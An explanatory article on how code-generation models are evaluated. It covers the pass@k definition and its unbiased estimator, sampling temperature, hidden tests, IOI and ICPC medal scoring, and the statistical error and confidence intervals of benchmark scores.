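# Pass@k, contest scores and medal claims as measures of code-generation ability

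## How generated programs are tested and how contests are scored

In code generation, a language model writes computer programs, usually from a description in ordinary English. A computer can run each program and check its answers, so researchers can score thousands of attempts automatically, which is much harder with essays or legal advice. They mostly report the results as pass rates. *Pass@1* is the probability that a single generated program passes every test for a problem, averaged over a set of problems, and *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k programs does. Developers also test systems on problems from programming contests meant for people, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). They add up the system's points and announce, for example, that the total is worth a gold medal.

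### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a run of spaces. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. One complete program produced this way is a *sample*.

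Two samples for the same problem usually differ, often in more than variable names. If one sample happens to start with a line that sorts the input and another with a line that builds a table, the rest of each program continues from that first line. The two samples can end up using different algorithms, one right and one wrong.

A setting known as temperature, T, controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

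$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.8 these become about 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07, so the less likely tokens still turn up regularly. At T = 0.2 the top token has a probability of 0.998, so repeated samples will almost always choose it at this step.

The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts count. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They found that a version with 679 million parameters had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. A low temperature keeps samples close to the model's most probable output, which helps when there is only one attempt. With a hundred attempts, near-copies of the same wrong program are no use, so more varied samples give a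 better result even if their average quality is somewhat lower. A pass rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

### Hidden tests

Software called a judge tests a program by running it on prepared inputs and checking each output. In contests, the judge also enforces limits on time and memory. Many contest problems have an easy solution that tries every possibility. It gives correct answers on small inputs but would run for hours on large ones, so the time limit forces contestants to find a better algorithm.

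Contest organisers keep the tests hidden during the contest because a program could otherwise store the expected answers and print them. The IOI's 2026 contest rules class it as cheating for contestants to work out the test data from the judge's feedback and then tailor a program to it.

Passing the tests is good evidence that a program is correct, but not proof. The judge tries a finite number of inputs, and a wrong program passes if none of them exposes its mistake. Researchers call such a program a *false positive*. Even carefully run contests have this problem. In Zhong's *IOI 2026*, a diary by the Swiss team, the contestant Myriam Faltin complains of weak test cases on one of the six tasks.

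Scoring by tests became the usual practice only after 2021. Before that, most researchers compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution, often using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words. Similar text is a poor sign that a program is correct. If a function should add 1 to every number in a list, a version that subtracts 1 is wrong but nearly identical to the reference, while a correct version rewritten with a loop shares much less text with it. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for Codex's samples, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher.

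The Codex team judged programs by running them, as a few researchers had done before, and released a benchmark for this purpose, HumanEval. It has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives a function's name and a short description, often with an example or two, and has to write the rest. The problems vary widely in difficulty. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, had a 0.9 probability of writing a correct function to add one to each number in a list. The probability was 0.17 for summing the odd numbers at even positions in a list and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of letters. The team wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had learned from code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems.

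HumanEval is now far too easy to separate the strongest models, but researchers still use its scoring method. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@1 on much harder contest problems.

### The International Olympiad in Informatics

The IOI is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, who compete as individuals. Under its 2026 rules, contestants have five hours for three tasks on each of two days. Each task is worth 100 points, so a perfect score is 600.

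The organisers give partial credit by dividing each task into subtasks, each with its own share of the points. An easier subtask might have only small inputs, so that a slow program can earn some points. A program's score on a subtask is normally its score on the worst test case, so failing one test can lose all of the subtask's points. If a contestant submits several programs, the judge keeps the best result for each subtask separately.

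In an example from the IOI rules, a contestant's first program earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on another, and the second program earns 0 and 40. The contestant's score for the task is 30 + 40 = 70, although each program alone earned only 40. An IOI score can therefore be higher than the score of any program the contestant wrote. Pass@1 measures something different, because it gives no credit for partial solutions and doesn't combine attempts.

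Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per task, at most one a minute except in the last 15 minutes of the day. After each submission they learn their score on every subtask. For a subtask they haven't fully solved, they also see the number of one low-scoring test and a brief reason, such as a wrong output or a timeout. They never see the test data or what their program printed. They have no internet access, and a single "ping" to another machine can lead to disqualification. IOI's 2025 rules had the same limit of 50 and the same scoring, apart from a detail of rounding.

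IOI medals depend on rank. The standing regulations set the gold cut-off at the highest score that gives gold to at least one twelfth of the contestants. The silver cut-off is the highest score at which at least a quarter have gold or silver, and the bronze cut-off is the highest score at which at least half have a medal. Leaving ties aside, the top 1/12 take gold, the next 1/6 silver and the next 1/4 bronze. The current version of the regulations dates from 2024, according to IOI's *Regulations* page.

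Zhong reports 375 participants for 2026. If all of them count towards the medals, a twelfth is 31.25, so the gold cut-off is the score of the contestant in 32nd place, and anyone tied at that score also gets gold. The silver and bronze cut-offs are the scores in 94th and 188th place.

The medal cut-offs depend on how the contestants score, so they move with the difficulty of the tasks. Ficek and colleagues give the gold cut-off as 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so a contestant with 400 points would have missed gold in 2025 but won it in 2026. Faltin found the second day of the 2026 contest depressingly hard, then learned from the scoreboard that she had won a bronze medal. The top contestant that year, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

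### The International Collegiate Programming Contest

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The judges accept or reject each program, with no partial credit, and give one of four reasons for a rejection: it didn't compile, it crashed, it ran out of time, or it gave a wrong answer.

ICPC's rules for the 2025 World Finals rank teams by the number of problems solved and break ties by lowest total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission on that problem. There is no penalty for programs that fail to compile or for failed attempts at a problem the team never solves.

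The ICPC adds penalty time for incorrect submissions instead of capping submissions at 50 as the IOI does, and the penalty applies only to problems that a team eventually solves. The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows that the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made 16 unsuccessful attempts at problem G, which added nothing to its total of 774 minutes.

Four teams won gold in 2025, the next four silver and the next four bronze. There were 12 problems. The winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, and no team solved problem C. Further down, the scoreboard is remarkably crowded:

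| Place | Team | Problems solved | Total time (minutes) | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1478 | Gold |
| 3 | Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1425 | Gold |
| 4 | Tsinghua University | 9 | 865 | Gold |
| 5 | Peking University | 9 | 887 | Silver |
| 8 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 9 | 1123 | Silver |
| 9 | University of Science and Technology of China | 9 | 1128 | Bronze |
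| 12 | Saratov State University | 9 | 1191 | Bronze |
| 13 | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | 9 | 1199 | None |
| 17 | Arizona State University | 9 | 1331 | None |

All fourteen teams ranked 4th to 17th solved nine problems. One won gold, four won silver, four won bronze and five won no medal. The University of Maryland came 14th, and the university's *UMD CS Team Achieves Best-Ever Finish at ICPC World Finals* attributes the gap between its team and the silver medallists to time penalties alone.

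The penalty for rejected submissions can decide whether a team wins gold or silver. The times of Tsinghua's nine accepted submissions add up to 785 minutes, and four rejected submissions on those problems added 20 minutes each, for a total of 865. The times of Peking's accepted submissions add up to 867 minutes, and one rejected submission brought its total to 887. Two more rejected submissions on problems it solved would have raised Tsinghua's total to 905 and given Peking the gold.

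So solving nine problems didn't correspond to any one medal at the 2025 finals. To rank an AI system among these teams, we also need to know when it submitted each program and how many of its submissions failed. The medal cutoffs can also change from year to year. ICPC's rules for the 2026 finals keep four golds but extend silver to 10th place and bronze to 20th, so under those rules the five nine-problem teams that won no medal in 2025 would have won bronze.

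Much of the remaining contest material comes from two websites, Codeforces and AtCoder. Codeforces holds frequent timed contests and gives each regular participant a numerical rating, which rises and falls with results against other rated participants. AtCoder, a Japanese site, has its own regular contests and ratings.

### Three claims behind a score

The claim that an AI system "solves" programming problems can mean that the model can generate a correct solution, that the system can pick out a correct solution from those generated, or that the system would have beaten human contestants.

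HumanEval results from 2021 show a wide gap between generating a correct program and selecting it. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one sample passed the tests. They then selected one sample per problem without using the test results, taking the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. The selected sample was correct for 44.5% of the problems. For another 33%, the rule chose a wrong program even though a correct one was among the 100.

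Contest systems have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they can write far more programs than they may submit. The system built by Ficek and colleagues generates up to 200 candidate programs for an IOI problem and submits ten of them. It repeats this for up to five rounds, which together use all 50 allowed submissions. A correct program that the system doesn't submit earns no points.

Whether the system would have beaten people also depends on how those people performed and the conditions they worked under. IOI contestants had five hours a day, 50 submissions per task and no internet, and their medals were based on a cut-off that applied only to that year's problems. A HumanEval pass rate can't show that a system would have beaten people, because the benchmark has no human contestants to rank the system against.

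## Pass@1 and pass@k: definition and estimation

Take a benchmark of M problems and fix the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. Each problem i then has its own probability p_i that a single sample passes all the tests, and pass@1 is the average of these probabilities. If the model writes k independent samples for problem i, they all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Pass@k is the average of that over the benchmark:

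$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

With k = 1 the formula reduces to pass@1. The three HumanEval functions mentioned earlier, with Codex's probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, show how it behaves for larger k:

| Function | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum the odd numbers at even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
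| Undo the letter scrambling | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

The model is nearly certain to solve the first function within two attempts. It is likely to solve the second within ten, and has a fair chance of solving the third within a hundred.

### From search budgets to independent samples

Chen and colleagues credited pass@k to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), but that paper doesn't use the name, and its measure was somewhat different. The SPoC system turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in English, into C++. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search combined them into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. In each trial the system compiled one program and ran it on a set of public tests. Kulal and colleagues reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs the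 system got right within B trials. With a budget of 100 trials, the best version of the system got 44.7% right, compared with about 25% for the most probable translation alone.

These trials weren't independent samples. The search never tried the same combination twice, it tried the likeliest ones first, and some versions used compiler errors to decide which lines to change. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k doesn't apply to such a sequence because no single p describes it. The system also had to choose one final program, which then had to pass hidden tests as well as the public ones. Pass@k doesn't require this choice. It counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples passes the full tests, which is equivalent to letting someone who knows the results pick the best sample.

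*Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) also used a budget, measuring the fraction of problems solved within B attempts. The Codex team replaced the search with repeated sampling from one model. This made the attempts independent, which allows a simple estimate of pass@k.

### The estimator and its proof

The p_i are unknown, so an evaluator must estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. The obvious way is to draw k samples per problem and count the problems where at least one passes. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100, and used the extra samples to get a steadier estimate.

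Suppose n samples for one problem include c correct ones. Pick k of the n at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible subsets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong programs. The estimate is the share of subsets with at least one correct program:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

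For n = 10 sampled programs, of which c = 3 are correct, and k = 5, there are 252 subsets of five programs. Of these, 21 contain only wrong programs, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. For k = 1, the formula gives c/n, the fraction of sampled programs that are correct.

The estimator is unbiased: if an evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, the estimates would average out to the true pass@k. To see why, take any particular subset S of k samples, chosen before seeing the results. Let F_S be 1 if every sample in S fails and 0 otherwise. Since S is just k independent samples, F_S has expected value (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the estimator is the average of F_S over all subsets, so

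$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{|S|=k}\mathbb{E}[F_S]=(1-p)^k$$

and the estimator has expected value 1 − (1 − p)^k. The subsets overlap, which makes the F_S correlated, but correlation doesn't affect the expected value of an average. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove the result this way.

The original proof by Chen and colleagues starts instead from the binomial distribution of c. It relies on the identity

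$$\binom{n}{c}\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\binom{n-k}{c}$$

which turns the expected value of the fraction into (1 − p)^k times the sum of all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials. Those probabilities add up to 1, which leaves (1 − p)^k.

The formula predates its use in code generation. *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016), a statistics paper on classification, uses the same kind of binomial ratio to estimate a power of a probability and notes that this ratio has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator.

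### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

The *plug-in estimate* is a shortcut that substitutes the observed pass rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3 correct samples out of 10, it gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832 for pass@5, well below the 0.917 above. Lee (2025) works through the same comparison in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*.

An estimator's quality depends on how it does across all the results a model could produce. If p is 0.3, the plug-in estimate from 3 correct samples out of 10 equals the true pass@5, 0.832, but the same model could also produce other counts.

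For a smaller example, let p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The evaluator sees 0, 1 or 2 correct samples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The plug-in estimates are 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. The unbiased estimates are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75.

The plug-in estimate falls more when c is below its mean than it rises when c is above it by the same amount, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. The curve is concave because its second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), is never positive. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The pass rate c/n has mean p, so the plug-in estimate is below 1 − (1 − p)^k on average whenever k is at least 2 and p is neither 0 nor 1.

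The plug-in estimate is also the chance of finding at least one correct program in k draws *with* replacement from the n samples. The same wrong program can come up twice, and drawing it again adds no new chance of success. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make this point about a related measure when they note that reusing an old run isn't the same as making a fresh one.

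The size of the error depends on n. For a single problem with p = 0.3, where the true pass@5 is 0.832, the formulas give these results:

| Samples drawn (n) | Average plug-in estimate | Average unbiased estimate | Standard deviation of the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.689 | 0.832 | 0.374 |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.209 |
| 25 | 0.803 | 0.832 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.056 |

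Two teams could therefore test the same model on this problem, one with 10 samples and the other with 100, and the second would on average report a plug-in score 6.5 percentage points higher. Chen and colleagues warned of this bias and found that some of it remains even when n is more than five times k. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also show the bias.

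The plug-in is too low on average, but some papers give the wrong reason for avoiding it. *QuestA* (2025), for example, rejects it for "excessive variance". In the table's example, its standard deviation is only slightly higher than that of the unbiased estimate with n = 10 (0.216 against 0.209), and lower with n = 5 (0.334 against 0.374).

### How many samples to draw

When n = k, there is only one subset, so the estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample passes and 0 if none does. This estimate is still unbiased but very noisy. In the example above, it is 1 with probability 0.832 and 0 otherwise, which gives the standard deviation of 0.374 in the first row. Drawing ten samples instead of five averages the estimate over 252 subsets and reduces the standard deviation to 0.209.

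That is a smaller gain than 252 independent repetitions would bring, because the subsets share samples. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance, which for pass@k is

$$\text{Var}=\sum_{r=1}^{k}w_r\left(q^{2k-r}-q^{2k}\right)$$

Here q = 1 − p is the probability that a sample fails, and w_r = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the probability that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r samples. Two such subsets contain 2k − r different samples, all of which must fail for both subsets to fail. As n grows, large overlaps become rare. Walder and Karkhanis show that for large n the variance falls in proportion to 1/n.

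Averaging over many problems reduces the noise further, so a benchmark score varies much less than the estimate for any one problem. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case error over all values of p and recommends drawing between 2k and 4k samples per problem. But according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report pass@1 from a single run, and few give the number of runs.

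On a hard problem, the estimate can be far from the true value. For the letter-scrambling function, with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 0.394. An evaluator who draws 200 samples has a 37% chance of getting no correct program, which gives an estimate of 0. One correct program gives 0.5, and two give 0.75. None of the possible estimates is close to 0.394, although they average 0.394 over many repeated evaluations. An estimate of 0 for one problem is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve it.

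The estimator needs at least k samples, because it counts subsets of size k. With fewer samples, no unbiased estimator exists. Any particular sequence of n passes and failures has probability p^c(1 − p)^(n−c), so the expected value of any estimate based on those results is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p when k is larger than n. Estimating pass@1000 from 100 samples per problem therefore requires extrapolation, which means assuming something about how the p_i are distributed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies ways of doing this.

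### Computing the estimate

The binomial coefficients quickly become enormous. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58, and dividing one such number by another can cause numerical errors. Chen and colleagues published a few lines of Python that avoid the problem by cancelling the common factors first:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

The product has only c factors, each between 0 and 1. For n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, it is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 1/12, so the pass@5 estimate is again 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.917.

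The code first checks whether n − c is smaller than k and, if so, returns 1. This is correct when n is at least k, because with fewer than k wrong programs, every subset of k programs must include a correct one. But the code doesn't check that n is at least k. With n = 5 and k = 10, it returns 1 for every problem, even those where all five samples failed.

### The same pass@1 can go with very different pass@k

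Suppose a model always solves half the problems in one benchmark and never solves the other half, while in a second benchmark it solves each problem half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.5 on both. On the first benchmark, more attempts don't help, so pass@10 is also 0.5. On the second, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so pass@10 is about 0.999. If the success probabilities p_i were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, pass@1 would again be 0.5 and pass@10 would be 10/11, or about 0.909.

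These two benchmarks are the extremes. Because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, pass@k always lies between pass@1 and 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k. It reaches the upper limit only when every problem has the same p, and the lower limit only when every p is 0 or 1. The largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them. Chen and colleagues measured a pass@10 of 46.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3%, so the problems must have varied widely in difficulty for the model.

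In general, pass@k depends on the whole distribution of the p_i. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it as an average over that distribution and shows that for large k the result depends on how many problems have p close to zero. The model will almost certainly solve any problem with p well above 1/k within k attempts, so the remaining failures come from the hardest problems. Pass@1 contains almost no information about those, since a problem with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0 contribute almost equally to it.

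An evaluator therefore has to compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results. Pooling the samples from all the problems and putting the overall pass rate into the formula makes the score too high. On the benchmark where the model solves half the problems every time and the rest never, the pooled pass rate is 0.5, which gives a pass@10 of 0.999 instead of the true 0.5. Applying the plug-in to each problem separately makes the score too low.

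### What "unbiased" doesn't promise

The proof takes the tests and the problems as given. In the formula, p_i is the chance of passing the tests, so an incorrect program that passes them counts as a success, and drawing more samples only makes the estimate of that flawed success rate more precise. A benchmark's problems may also differ from the ones a user cares about, and as Milletarì and Kundu note, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

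The proof assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Suppose the testing software stored the model's first reply to each prompt and returned it every time. All n samples would be copies of one program, so c would be either 0 or n, and the estimate would be either 0 or 1. Its average would be p for every k. A system that reads the judge's verdict and revises its program also breaks the assumption, because its later attempts depend on the earlier ones.

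Attempts by different systems need a different formula. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging tools for coding agents, considers k agents that each make one attempt. If agent m solved the problem in c_m of its n test runs, the estimated chance that at least one agent succeeds is

$$1-\prod_{m=1}^{k}\frac{n-c_m}{n}$$

If one agent succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs and another in 5 of 10, the estimate is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This has the same form as the plug-in estimate, but it is unbiased because each factor comes from a separate set of runs, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. The plug-in multiplies the same observed failure rate by itself, so if that rate is too high, it is too high in every factor.

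### Scores that resemble pass@k

At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the model writes the same program every time. Each p_i is then either 0 or 1, and pass@1 is the share of problems where that program is right. Chen and colleagues computed the pass@1 of Codex-S this way. The score is useful to someone who will run the model at temperature 0, but it can differ from pass@1 at a higher temperature. A problem that the model solves in 40% of samples at temperature 0.8 contributes 0.4 to pass@1 there and either 0 or 1 at temperature 0. The difference between a temperature-0 pass@1 and a pass@10 measured at temperature 0.8 also can't be attributed entirely to the nine extra attempts, because the distribution of programs has changed too.

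Pass@1 can also be confused with the share of tests passed. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests scores 0.95 on that measure but counts as a failure for pass@1. The 2021 paper that introduced APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, reported both figures because so few programs passed every test. The Codex paper used only the stricter measure, which requires passing every test.

An agent can pass a much larger share of tests than of tasks. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. On average, the agent's changes passed 80% of the hidden tests for a task, but they resolved only one of the five tasks. One failed attempt passed 99.7% of the tests because all 644 tests of existing behaviour still passed and only the two tests of the requested fix failed. Five tasks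 from a single project can't show how large this difference usually is.

A high share of passed tests isn't a reliable sign that a program is nearly right, either. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models in some runs by rewarding only programs that passed every test, and in others by rewarding programs in proportion to the tests they passed. For their main model, partial credit changed pass@1 only from 40.6% to 40.9%, and pass@16 fell from 57.6% to 55.6%, although one would expect partial credit to help on hard problems, where complete solutions are rare. Li and colleagues explain that a brute-force program or one fitted to the particular tests can pass many of them, while a sound program with one small mistake can fail most.

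The worst of these confusions is putting tests into the pass@k formula in place of samples. Jiang and colleagues describe an implementation that sets n to the number of tests and c to the number that a single program passes. For a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests, the formula gives a "pass@5" of 1 − 6/252 = 0.976, and for one that passes 2 of 5, it gives 1.000. Both programs are wrong, and both passed only 40% of their tests. The result is the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passes, which is close to certain for almost any program that does something right. The correct values in each case are n = 1 and c = 0, which give an estimate of 0 for pass@1 and no estimate for pass@5.

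In simulated data from Jiang and colleagues, the mistake raised the average score from 0.042 to 0.966. They present it as current practice, but the only faulty implementation they show is in their own benchmark, CodeBench, so their paper is better evidence of how much the mistake inflates scores than of how common it is. Their remedy, "reliability@k", is the standard estimator with n set to the number of complete runs. The name is misleading because the measure still requires only one success among k attempts. An agent that succeeds in one run out of eight gets a reliability@5 of 0.625.

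## Sources of error in a pass rate

If a model scores 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems with one sample per problem, a second run will probably give a slightly different score because the model will write different programs. Another 164 problems of the same kind would also change the score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of random error. For M problems with n samples each, the variance of the pass@1 estimate is

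$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{M}\left[\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets reflects how much the problems differ in difficulty for the model. The second reflects how much the model's samples differ on the same problem, and only this term shrinks as n grows.

With one sample per problem, the two terms always add up to P(1 − P), where P is the model's expected score. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is therefore the square root of P(1 − P)/M. At a 50% pass rate this is 3.9 percentage points for 164 problems and 14.4 points for 12 problems, the number at the 2025 ICPC finals. Extra samples reduce it only so far:

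| Samples per problem | Standard error, 164 problems | Standard error, 12 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 14.4 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points | 10.2 points |

The last two rows assume that the p_i follow a U-shaped distribution, with many problems near 0 or 1, which Wang found to fit real results well. Under this assumption, at a 50% score, half the variance comes from the samples and half from the choice of problems. Taking ten samples per problem removes most of the sampling variance. Only adding problems can reduce the variance from problem choice, and halving the remaining error takes four times as many problems.

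The second source of error, the choice of problems, matters only when a score is used to draw conclusions about other problems, such as next year's. It doesn't affect a claim that a system solved ten of the problems at a given contest.

Published error bars don't always cover both sources of error. Wang criticises benchmark builders who run a model several times on the same problems and report only the spread of the scores, since this leaves out the error from the choice of problems. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) computes a pass@k estimate for each problem and derives the standard error from the spread of those estimates. These error bars reflect both sources, because each estimate also contains some sampling noise, although the paper describes them as showing only variation across problems.

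### Comparing two models on the same problems

Two models usually find the same problems hard, and a comparison can take advantage of this. For models A and B,

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

If two models attempt the same problems, their results tend to have a positive covariance, which makes the difference between their pass rates less noisy.

Suppose model A solves 82 of 164 problems and model B solves 92, a lead of 6.1 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But suppose B solved 13 problems that A missed, and A solved only 3 that B missed. The standard error is then 2.4 points, and the lead is fairly convincing. If B had instead solved 40 that A missed, and A had solved 30 that B missed, the standard error would be 5.1 points. Both cases give the same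 totals, which is a good reason to publish results for each problem.

Wang calculated that, with one sample per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing the results or averaging over many samples lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because, once the results are paired, the samples usually contribute more noise than the choice of problems.

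Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs agree more closely, but unlike averaging, it doesn't make comparisons between models more reliable. On CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can predict what short programs do, Wang found that most of the noise came from the samples at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of problems at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

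The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, so it works poorly for small benchmarks. In a 12-problem contest, a system that solves every problem gets an interval of 100% to 100%, and one that solves 11 gets 76% to 107%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true pass rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

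They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed score p̂ and z = 1.96 is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2M}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{M}+\frac{z^2}{4M^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{M}}$$

If a model solves all 12 problems in a contest, the 95% Wilson interval for its long-run pass rate on similar problems is 76% to 100%. If it solves 11, the interval is 65% to 99%, so a model that misses only one problem could still have a long-run pass rate of about two thirds.

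The formula also assumes the problems are independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals were too narrow when questions came in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Subtasks of the same IOI task are similarly related, so 20 subtasks from six tasks provide less information than 20 separate problems.

### Bayesian alternatives to pass@k

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose ranking models with a Bayesian method instead of pass@k. The method starts with a distribution of plausible values for each p_i and updates it with the results. If every value of p_i is equally plausible at the start, the estimate after c successes in n samples is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The score is the average of these estimates, and the method also gives an interval around it.

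Hariri and colleagues tested how many runs different scores need to rank models reliably, using four sets of mathematics contest problems rather than code. They ran each model 80 times per question, took the ranking from all 80 runs as correct, and counted how many runs each score needed before its ranking matched that one and stopped changing. With 11 models, the Bayesian score needed about 44 runs on average on one contest and 27 on another. The best of the pass@k scores they tried (k = 2, 4 and 8) needed about 70 and 49. On a third set, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the Bayesian ranking didn't reliably settle within 80 runs.

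These gains don't come from the Bayesian part of the method. The estimate (c + 1)/(n + 2) increases linearly with c, so it always ranks models in the same order as plain pass@1, as Hariri and colleagues prove. Their reference ranking is also a pass@1 ranking, so the experiment shows that pass@1 from a few runs predicts pass@1 from 80 runs better than pass@k does. But pass@8 measures something different, and one model can have a lower pass@1 than another but a higher pass@8.

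The intervals are the more useful contribution. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. The method ranked them correctly 84% of the time after 80 runs per question, and needed about 200 runs per question to reach 95%. Hariri and colleagues also ranked 20 real models on the 2025 examination, giving models the same rank if the data couldn't separate them, and this produced 11 ranks.

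However, the intervals treat the questions as fixed, so they cover only the error from sampling. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one. A related paper, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), keeps pass@k as one of several ways to rank models from the same table of results.

### Temperature

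The settings used to run a model change the p_i, so intervals of this kind don't cover their effect. Temperature is the best-known example. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) gives each question a "temperature profile", the probability of a correct answer at each temperature. With these profiles, it is easy to see how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions as temperature changes.

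Suppose a benchmark has two problems. At a low temperature, the model solves the first with probability 0.9 on each attempt and never solves the second. At a high temperature, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. Pass@1 falls from 0.45 to 0.40 as the temperature rises, while pass@10 rises from 0.50 to 0.83. With ten attempts, the model almost always solves the first problem at either temperature, and the higher temperature gives it a 0.65 chance of solving the second.

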